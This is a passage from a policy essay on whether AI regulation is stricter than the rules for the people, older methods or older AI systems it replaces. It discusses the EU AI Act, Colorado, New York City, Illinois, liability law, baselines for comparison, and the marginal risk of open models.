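John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, two leading advocates of counting side harms, argued that helpful side effects are rarer than harmful ones because organised groups push risks onto people who have no say, while officials have no reason to give away benefits that win them no support. Rascoff and Revesz answer that several groups usually fight over a rule, that a group seeking a rule gains allies if the rule also helps other people, and that an official gains nothing by working to remove a benefit. Rascoff and Revesz are more convincing, but both pairs argue from incentives and examples, and neither counted how often each kind of side effect occurs.

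A claimed side harm can also turn out to be very small. Ozone near the ground damages the lungs, but it also blocks a little ultraviolet light. In 1999 a federal appeals court told the EPA to consider this benefit when it set a stricter limit on ozone. In 2001 the agency concluded that any additional cataracts and skin cancers would be negligible compared with the gain to health. Gruenspecht, the economist who studied old cars, and a colleague argued that the agency had given the evidence too little weight.

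Huber's side can accept that the calculation should include a rule's helpful side effects as well as its harmful ones. In the earlier example, a rule that sent ten users back to the old option raised total harm by 15 units. If the same rule also prevented 20 units of some other harm, total harm would instead fall by 5 units.

Some of Rascoff and Revesz's own examples support Huber's argument. They point out that aspirin, first sold as a painkiller, also prevents heart attacks, and that in 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy. These unexpected benefits come from products rather than rules, so the public loses them when an agency keeps a product off the market.

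### Who should have to prove what?

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends putting the burden of proof on companies. Under the *strong precautionary principle*, a government presumes that it should regulate anything that poses a serious threat, even if the science is unsettled, and whoever wants to go ahead has to overcome that presumption. Sunstein had called the principle paralysing because regulation can also be dangerous, so the principle would forbid every course of action. Sachs answers that American drug approval already works this way, and that the law can let a company overcome the presumption by proving that a product's benefits outweigh its costs.

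Sachs's main concern is missing information. Under American chemicals law in 2011, the EPA had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and the law required no routine risk assessment. As a result, basic toxicity data did not exist for most of the chemicals in toys, cookware and food packaging. He thinks companies would do the research if they could not sell without it.

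His proposal avoids Huber's criticism only if a company may argue that its product is safer than the one it would replace, an argument the FDA could not consider for aspartame. Sachs's definition doesn't refer to a product's age, either. The untested chemicals that worried him were already in people's homes, and a rule that put the burden of proof only on makers of new chemicals would have left them there.

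*Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* (Percival, 2006) defends a weaker version, which 178 countries endorsed at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not specify how strict those measures should be. Percival therefore thinks that critics misrepresent the principle when they describe it as a demand to halt innovation.

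Huber could agree with most of this. Percival's main examples of governments acting too late are lead and asbestos, which were established products. His leading example of strict action against a theoretical risk is the Montreal Protocol, but when it was signed in 1987, CFCs had been in use for half a century and researchers had already reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. These cases support stricter rules for dangerous existing products at least as much as for new ones.

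Huber thought American courts were biased against new technology and should defer more to expert agencies. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) question the proposal to defer more than the claim of bias. They write that people who want to give experts so much power have "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof." They also note that Huber measures risk in deaths and illness, while the public may care about other things, and that it matters how a society distributes its risks.

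Neither objection shows that displacement is rare or harmless. If people would accept more deaths overall to avoid a danger that others impose on them, that preference may justify a strict rule, but it doesn't show that the rule reduces total risk.

### How often are early warnings false?

Strict rules would be a poor bargain if most early warnings turned out to be false. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and checked each against the scientific evidence. They counted a case as false only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected danger did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

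- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return, and it did not.
- In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin.
- The FDA was slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, and the science was still unsettled for another third. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

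The count shows that critics of precaution often choose bad examples. The 88 cases are not a random sample of regulations, so they can't be used to estimate how often regulators are wrong. The definition also makes a false alarm hard to establish, because unsettled cases don't count as false alarms. Among cases that were clearly either real dangers or false alarms, about one in eight was a false alarm.

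A stronger reply from Huber's side is that even if a new technology is dangerous, the alternative may be more dangerous. Food irradiation fits his thesis closely, because keeping it out of use left people with more contaminated food.

Hansen and Tickner also dispute the claim that precaution stopped the United States from building reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By late 1975, American power companies had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine more, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Anyone who blames displacement on a regulation has to rule out causes like these.

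Regulators can sometimes avoid choosing between two dangers. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted amount instead of banning nitrites, and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals. Hansen, Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, conclude that such trade-offs are not an argument against precaution, but that regulators should always look for and try to reduce them.

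### Temporary bans with experiments

Wansley would extend his proposal for e-cigarettes to new technologies in general. An agency would ban or limit a technology for a fixed time while running experiments. This is a middle course between keeping a technology out until someone proves it safe and allowing it until someone proves it dangerous. The agency could impose the restriction without the usual rule-making procedure, and courts would have less power to intervene. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to begin making a permanent rule or lift the restriction.

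In the two-period example, suppose one user in twenty tries the new option during the first period and the regulator can still withdraw it afterwards. Expected harm in that period is 9.9 instead of 10, and the total over both periods is 14.5, slightly lower than with waiting. The larger benefit is the information the trial produces, because waiting has no value without it.

Wansley accepts that this would not work for every risk. Nobody can ethically run a randomised experiment on a catastrophe, and if a harm takes decades to appear, the ban would have to last for decades. Both problems apply to CFCs. Experiments also cannot settle disagreements about values. Established competitors would profit from a temporary ban, so they would have reason to press for longer experiments, which makes the fixed end date essential.

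### Features to check

A regulator can ask the following questions about the features of any new technology. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for a strict rule.

| Feature | What to find out |
|---|---|
| The harm outlasts the use | How long would the damage continue if everyone stopped today? |
| Use spreads faster than evidence | How many people would be at risk before a study could detect the harm? |
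| The worst case is worse than the old option's | How bad and how likely is the worst case for each, in the same units? |
| Delay would bring an answer | Which study would settle the question, by what date, and what result would change the decision? |
| The old option is tolerable for now | How much harm would it do during the delay, including to people who go without? |
| The rule works | How much harm does it prevent per user, and how many users would it drive away? |
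| Controls are cheaper to build in than to add | What do they cost on a new unit and on an old one? |

In 1930, CFCs had the first two features, but nobody could have said which study would settle the question, and the gases they replaced were poisoning people. By 1974, the dangerous gases were the CFCs already in use, and scientists knew what to measure. For chlorinated Tris, a laboratory test could answer the question, so a short delay is easy to justify.

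Delaying a new technology and holding it to a permanently stricter standard require different justifications. To justify a delay, a regulator should show that the harm would be hard to reverse, that evidence to resolve the uncertainty is coming, and that the old option is tolerable in the meantime. A permanent standard has to reduce total harm even after counting the harm from whatever people use instead. If it is also stricter than the standard for old units, the difference should reflect the cost of upgrading them. Old technologies can also do lasting damage and carry tail risks, and regulators have as much reason to be strict with those that do.

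## Which AI rules are stricter than the rules for what AI replaces?

The displacement argument applies to AI only where the law is stricter on an AI system than on the person, simpler method or older AI system that people would use instead. As of December 2026, most laws aimed at AI set requirements for software that don't apply to a person doing the same job. Far fewer treat new AI more strictly than old AI, and the main one is the European Union's AI Act.

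### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and serving as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The company must also make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and keep monitoring it after sale.

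Before the first sale, the supplier has to check that the system meets these requirements, a step called a *conformity assessment*. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside body to do the assessment. The supplier of a hiring tool assesses its own product. Self-assessment is milder than the screening Huber described because nobody has to grant permission, but the supplier still has to establish compliance in advance.

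A recruiter who reads the same applications by hand has none of these duties. Discrimination and data-protection law applies to the employer either way, but no one has to document how the recruiter learned to judge candidates or measure how often they are wrong. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, attributes the extra requirements to risks "inherent to AI systems", such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. Recruiters can be biased, unpredictable and opaque too. Scale is a better justification, since one faulty program can make the same mistake at a thousand employers.

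An employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter check the software's ranking. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose AI assistant. Recruiters still rank candidates, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and perhaps to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use makes the company responsible for a high-risk system under the Act. If it doesn't, a strict rule on hiring software could push employers towards assistants that nobody has assessed for hiring, as well as towards unaided recruiters.

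None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated that month.

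The amendments also narrowed the rules slightly. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery moves to the machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. That seems right for a hiring tool, because the duties are nearly the same but start sixteen months later.

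### How old AI systems keep their exemption

The delay also means that more systems will escape the duties altogether. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design undergoes "significant changes". The exemption has no end date for private companies, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

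Like New Source Review, this rule grandfathers existing technology until it is modified, but it is more generous. Each American boiler had to qualify for the exemption by its own construction date. In Europe, according to the amending regulation, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling others of the same type and model, with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. An exempt program can therefore gain new customers every year, with each copy costing almost nothing to make, whereas an exempt boiler was limited to its own capacity.

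Suppliers therefore have a reason to get a design onto the market before December 2027, even if only one customer buys it. A competitor that launches a similar tool just after that date has to meet every requirement. If the later tool is safer, this is the new-source bias Stavins described.

The law treats systems that generate text, images, sound or video differently. Their suppliers must mark the output as artificial. Systems already on the market in August 2026 were exempt for only four more months and had to comply by 2 December 2026, even if their design had not changed. Lawmakers could have set a similar deadline for old hiring tools.

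Shavell's argument for leniency partly supports the exemption. A supplier may find it easy to record the sources of its training data while collecting it, but difficult to reconstruct them years later. But his argument weakens as equipment ages, and software ages much faster than furnaces.

### What counts as a significant change?

*Recital 177*, on the European Commission's website, explains that a significant change is in substance the same as a "substantial modification", a term the AI Act also uses for systems that already comply. Changes to those systems are compared with what the conformity assessment covered. Updates that the supplier planned and assessed there in advance generally don't count as substantial modifications.

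An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, so it may have no list of planned changes to compare an update with. A supplier that has complied with the Act could therefore be freer to update its product than one that relies on the exemption. The Commission is preparing guidelines on modifications, which may settle how to treat exempt systems.

CERRE uses a retailer's hiring software to show how hard it can be to draw the line. The software ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are less clear:

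- The retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how well it works for different demographic groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the supplier provided.
- The supplier replaces the underlying AI model with a newer one, which makes the rankings much more accurate or much less so.

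Another of the paper's examples shows that the trigger can miss a dangerous change. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets its alarms partly by the first one's score. The supplier updates the first system using data from a larger group of patients, following a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The update probably isn't a substantial modification. But it slightly changes what the scores mean, so the second system may become worse at raising the alarm even though nobody has changed it.

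As with the New Source Review trigger, the legal test is the change to one unit, even though the risk depends on how that unit affects everything around it.

### Does the change rule discourage updates?

The change rule could discourage updates. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with the AI Act would cost the supplier of an exempt hiring tool €300,000, and that an update making the tool fairer would bring in €200,000 in extra sales. Without the AI Act, the supplier would release the update. If every tool had to comply regardless of age, a supplier that stayed in business would already have paid the €300,000, so it would also release the update. Under the change rule, releasing the update would trigger the €300,000 cost, which is more than the update would earn, so the supplier would hold it back.

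The supplier may not hold the update back for long. Once it has two such updates ready, together worth €400,000, it is better off releasing both and complying. The rule would then have only delayed the first improvement.

There is little evidence that suppliers will behave this way. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a German law firm's advice to companies, recommends documenting a system's design before the deadline and then controlling changes carefully. This shows that lawyers see the exemption as worth protecting, but not that any company has withheld an update. No study can measure the effect on exempt systems until the duties begin.

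Bushnell and Wolfram found lower investment at exempt coal plants, which suggests that some AI suppliers will also invest less in exempt tools. But a boiler could run for decades with little investment, whereas a hiring tool often depends on another company's AI model, and its supplier may have to switch models if that one is withdrawn. Customers will also compare an old tool with newer ones that improve every few months. The exemption will probably matter most for specialised software that changes slowly, such as scoring systems that banks or insurers build once and use for years.

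### Colorado's duty to explain

Colorado also regulates AI in hiring, but it doesn't exempt old software. Its first act, from 2024, would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the act was due to take effect. The state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

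The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology to help make such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, to the extent "commercially reasonable".

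Colorado's rule depends on the date of the decision, so the same duties apply to a ten-year-old system as to a new one. Updating a system doesn't end any exemption, either. If an update is likely to affect the system's results, the developer only has to notify the companies that use the system. Colorado therefore avoids both the new-source bias and the modification trigger in the European rules.

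The law treats software more strictly than people. It lets applicants ask for an explanation and a second opinion when a program rejects them, but gives them no such right when a recruiter rejects them without a program's help. It also exempts simple tools, including calculators and any spreadsheet that needs human analysis and doesn't use machine learning. An employer who scores applicants in such a spreadsheet doesn't have to notify them, even if the criteria have no proven link to job performance.

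Under Colorado's new law, a company must explain a bad outcome for a person only if it used automated technology to reach that outcome. The law therefore only partly fits the description in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which says it shifts the focus from the technology to its outcomes.

The additional burden is fairly light. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company generally gets sixty days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one person's time. Hospitals and doctors are largely exempt except as employers. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are largely exempt too, and many insurers are exempt if they follow the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms.

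The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year's delay on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

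### Audits in New York and a ban in Illinois

Unlike Colorado, New York City lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began to enforce this rule, Local Law 144, in July 2023. The auditor compares how often the tool selects men and women, and people of different races and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result, although it could then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

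The employer doesn't have to audit its human interviewers in this way, even if they select very different shares of men and women. The city's law requires a new audit every year for old and new tools alike, but it covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Under the city's rules, an employer can keep using the software without an audit if it treats the software's score as one factor among several and gives it no more weight than the others.

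Illinois has gone further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and, with the patient's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it talk to patients as a therapist would, and they must review any treatment plan it suggests. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

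Illinois also bars unlicensed people from offering therapy, but a person can study, pass the exams and get a licence, while an AI system can't get one however good its results are. Self-help books, peer support and religious counselling remain legal if they aren't presented as therapy. A chatbot that offers self-help material may also be exempt, but not if it presents itself as a therapist.

Since a ban allows nobody to keep using AI therapy, it can't make it safer for remaining users, and the earlier calculation of the effect on total harm simplifies to *d*(*b* − *a*). A ban that works therefore reduces total harm only if AI therapy is more harmful than what its users turn to instead, which for some is no therapy.

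Illinois also has a milder law on AI in employment. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell applicants and workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The ban on discrimination adds little because the state's human rights law already covered employers' decisions, but the duty to give notice applies only to AI.

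### Liability by date of sale

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not single out AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes clear that software counts as a product, which lawyers disagreed about under the old 1985 directive. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. If a case is so technically complex that the injured person would struggle to prove a defect, a court may presume one.

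This also treats old and new products differently. Someone injured by a diagnostic program sold in November 2026 has to rely on the old law, while someone injured by an identical program sold in January 2027 can use the new one. The new law also has a kind of modification trigger, since a substantially modified product counts as new for some purposes. The incentive to avoid updates should be weaker than under the AI Act, because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update.

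The directive also makes liability stricter for software than for the people it replaces. In most European countries, a patient whose doctor misses a tumour has to show that the doctor was careless, but if a defective program misses it, the patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it matters much more for medical software than for hiring software.

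### Where people face the stricter rule

A doctor needs a medical degree, years of supervised practice, a licence and usually malpractice insurance, while a general-purpose chatbot can answer many of the same questions with none of these. Regulators generally classify a product by its intended use, so a company that sells diagnostic medical software may need approval for it, but a company whose chatbot happens to discuss symptoms usually doesn't.

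Colorado's act exempts conversational software that provides information or recommendations, as long as nobody markets or configures it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid such decisions. Loan officers can't exempt themselves from lending law by publishing similar terms.

Drivers must pass a test, hold a licence and, in most places, carry insurance. In the United States, a carmaker doesn't need approval before selling software that steers and brakes if a licensed driver remains responsible. Companies that run driverless cars often need permits and insurance.

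In these cases, regulation may push people toward AI rather than away from it. Strict licensing makes doctors and therapists scarcer and more expensive, which gives patients a reason to ask a chatbot instead. If the chatbot is worse, strict licensing raises total risk.

Many of the most important rules apply to both AI and what it replaces, so anyone who looks only at laws with "AI" in the title will overestimate how much stricter the law is on AI. An employer that discriminates is liable whether a manager or a program chose the candidates. Under Colorado's act, using automated technology is no defence, and complying with the act doesn't excuse breaking another law. Negligence law applies to a hospital that relies on a careless doctor and to one that carelessly relies on bad software.

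### Should the law ignore the technology?

AEI, the think tank that wants the same liability law for humans and machines, would remove most of these differences. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the same job whether a person or an AI made the decision. A technology-neutral rule also gives employers no reason to choose a human recruiter when an AI would do the job better.

But the same rule can be harder to enforce against AI. Herbosch points out in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that nobody writes the decision procedure of a machine-learning system. Its developers often can't predict what it will do and may be unable to explain a decision afterwards. Someone who has to prove carelessness or discrimination may therefore have little evidence. A neutrally worded law would then be more lenient towards AI in practice.

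An investigator can also test hiring software for sex discrimination by running it on thousands of test applications and changing only the applicant's sex, which is impossible with a recruiter. To do this, the investigator needs access to the program and must know which version the employer used.

Herbosch criticises both the AI Act and an American proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. He argues that each tends to defeat its own aims. He prefers a few narrow requirements, such as good documentation and clear accountability, which would help existing law work. These would still apply only to AI, but they would make it easier to hold AI to the same standard as people without raising that standard. If complying with them cost little, they would also drive few users away.

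Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that existing law is the wrong place to start and that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as its individual uses. Some dangers come from what a general-purpose system can do, and no regulator of hiring or medicine is responsible for them. Technology neutrality offers little help with these dangers, because there may be no human doing the same job, and so no existing rules to copy.

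In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski warns that laws built around risk tend to assume that people will use a technology and that regulators only need to fix its faults. Such laws also deal badly with harms that are hard to count. A comparison of total risk has the same weakness. It can count the qualified applicants a program rejects, but it easily leaves out whether they can learn the reason and challenge the decision. Colorado's duty to explain may be worth having for that reason, even if it does not reduce the number of bad decisions.

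The case for technology-neutral rules is strongest where AI does an existing job and the harm is easy to define, because a regulator can hold people and machines to the same standard for results and require additional records of what the machine does. The case is weakest for dangers that come from scale or general capability, which a single recruiter or doctor does not pose.

### Where the premise holds

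| Law | Compared with a person doing the job | Compared with older AI | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Much stricter | Stricter, until the older system changes significantly | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's act | Somewhat stricter | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's bias audits | Stricter | The same | Enforced since July 2023 |
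| Illinois's therapy law | Stricter, since AI can't get a licence | The same | In force since August 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Often stricter for injuries | Stricter for products sold after the start date | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

The law is most clearly stricter on AI than on what it replaces when the AI is built for hiring or sold as therapy. General-purpose chatbots face lighter rules than the licensed professionals whose work they often do. The law is stricter on new AI than on old AI mainly in the European Union, where the most demanding duties have not yet taken effect.

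## What should AI be compared with, and how is avoided harm counted?

AI can be safer than one alternative and more dangerous than another. Whether a rule on AI is too strict therefore depends on the *baseline*, the alternative that AI is compared with.

### Seven possible baselines

Suppose a company sells a program that checks eye photographs for a disease that can cause blindness. The program misses 80 of every 1,000 patients who have the disease. The table compares the program with seven baselines, using invented figures.

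| Baseline | Cases missed per 1,000 | Does the program miss fewer? |
|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | 0 | No |
| The best expert | 40 | No |
| A careful and competent doctor | 70 | No |
| The average doctor | 100 | Yes |
| The service people actually get | 150 | Yes |
| No service | 1,000 | Yes |
| Existing software | 60 | No |

The care people get is worse than the care an average doctor provides, because some patients wait too long for an appointment and others never get one.

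To assess total risk, the program should be compared with whatever patients would use without it (*b* in the earlier formula). Suppose a regulator keeps the program off the market because it does worse than a careful and competent doctor. If patients go back to the service they actually get, it misses 70 more of every 1,000 cases than the program would. If every patient sees a careful and competent doctor instead, 10 fewer cases are missed, and if they all use the existing software, 20 fewer are missed.

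A small group of patients with no alternative can change whether a program reduces the total number of missed cases. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise see a careful and competent doctor and the other 20 would see nobody. About 89 cases would go undetected without the program, compared with 80 with it, even though the program misses a larger share of cases than the doctor does. A regulator could do better by allowing the program only for patients who have no doctor.

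A regulator has to count false alarms as well as missed cases, because a program that diagnosed the disease in everyone would miss nobody. The regulator also has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

Often nobody knows the error rate of the existing service. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that the correct answers needed to measure it may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known, especially for long-standing systems that people consider safe by convention. They propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace without knowing the error rate of either.

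### Must AI be as good as people?

In *Regulating AI*, Furman, a Harvard economist, advises regulators to "compare AI with humans, not to the Almighty." He also wants them to count the harm from slower progress, such as cancer deaths from delayed drug discovery. He thinks the European approach delays AI until someone proves it absolutely safe. That overstates the law, since the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, not eliminate them.

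Furman would not require AI to perform as well as people at first. AI can be more convenient, and he expects it to improve faster than people do, so he counts its future improvement as a benefit of allowing it now.

This argument depends on whether AI has to be in use to improve. Suppose an eye program misses 110 of 1,000 cases in its first year, when a doctor would miss 100, and then misses 10 fewer each year. With the same number of cases every year, it makes up the difference by the end of its third year and is 20 cases ahead by the end of its fourth. If the program improves only by examining real patients, allowing it early reduces total harm. But if the company could improve it just as quickly by testing it on old photographs, the regulator could wait a year and avoid the 10 extra missed cases.

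### Do people judge AI's opacity by a double standard?

Some people object to AI, even if it makes fewer mistakes than humans, because nobody can explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant looks well groomed, then sincerely give a different reason. People usually explain their decisions in a few sentences, which don't describe what happened in the brain.

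Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind a person would give. They criticise a British parliamentary committee that wanted regulators to be able to demand more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. In the eye example, if a more transparent program missed 95 cases instead of 80, its transparency would have to prevent at least 15 missed cases to make up for its lower accuracy.

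In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise does look doubtful. As with hiring software, a hidden flaw in one program can affect far more people than one person's bias, so an explanation that helps someone find the flaw is more valuable. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation where they think it is justified.

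Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that holding algorithms to a higher standard than people wrongly implies that algorithms are more dangerous and discourages their use. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports researchers' concern that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people could reduce social welfare. The magazine adds that this holds only if the algorithms are more accurate, which must be shown in each field.

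Equal treatment could also mean raising the standard for people. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, observes that call centres keep full transcripts of what AI agents say but check only samples of what their human staff say. He would monitor people for fatigue and audit them for bias, even if this raised labour costs. Like extending pollution limits to old power stations, this would remove the existing option's regulatory advantage. But constant monitoring harms employees, unlike software, and the comparison should include that harm.

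### "Careful and competent" drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two baselines for self-driving cars. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government can't authorise any self-driving car under the Act until the principles take effect.

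The two aims can conflict. Suppose careful and competent drivers have two crashes per million miles, average drivers have four and a self-driving car has three. If the car replaced average drivers for 100 million miles, it would prevent 100 crashes, but it would fail the careful-and-competent test. A car that passed that test could still make travel more dangerous if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken a safer train. Only the aim of safer roads resembles a test of total risk, and it leaves out harm elsewhere.

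*Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation on draft principles published in June 2026, proposed that self-driving cars must be as safe as careful and competent drivers, but need not be safer. This is already stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The government argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, that it would go beyond international rules, and that it would delay the safety benefits of self-driving cars. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final principles are due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association.

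When Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked about three possible safety standards for self-driving cars, everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general. They disagreed about whether the cars should be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or just safer than the average driver. In a later government consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the careful-and-competent standard and 39 percent opposed it. Respondents were people and organisations that chose to reply, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

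The government also held six public workshops. Participants moderately supported the standard, and they liked it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A separate report by DG Cities found that a standard above "careful and competent" could greatly increase public support for self-driving cars. A stricter standard might therefore reduce total risk if it persuaded more people to use a safer technology, though it could also delay the cars or make them more expensive.

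The draft has no numerical target. The government said that too few self-driving cars were operating in Britain to provide enough data to test against one, and that crash statistics would arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car. Instead, it would check whether the car drives well, for example by anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The government assumes that cars that pass these checks will make the roads safer, and it must report each year on how they perform.

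"Careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. But a self-driving car must meet that standard before anyone may use it, whereas a careless driver who has passed the test can usually keep driving until the police or a court intervenes. In Huber's terms, the car faces screening and the licensed driver mostly faces standard-setting.

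A similar international rule requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers to keep monitoring the system after sale (UN News, 2026). The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the rule on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose advice was not legally binding, recommended a different test. Governments should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". If so, some unavoidable risk would not be a reason to keep the cars off the road. In the earlier example, the car with three crashes per million miles would pass this test if it replaced average drivers.

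### Marginal risk and open AI models

Comparing an AI system with the average human professional makes little sense for misuse, because nobody needs a service that helps criminals. Researchers often estimate *marginal risk* instead, which is the risk a new system adds to what existing tools already make possible.

The term is common in debates about open AI models, whose developers publish the numerical weights that make them work. Anyone can then run or alter a copy, and the developer can't withdraw it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of such a model:

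1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. In their own analysis, from early 2024, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. AI models have become far better at hacking since then. The analysis also found that open models added considerable risk in making sexual images of people without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but open models made this much easier for people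 without editing skills.

Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledge that their method leaves out a model's benefits, what is lost by not releasing it, and dangers nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm a model will do later, because users can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

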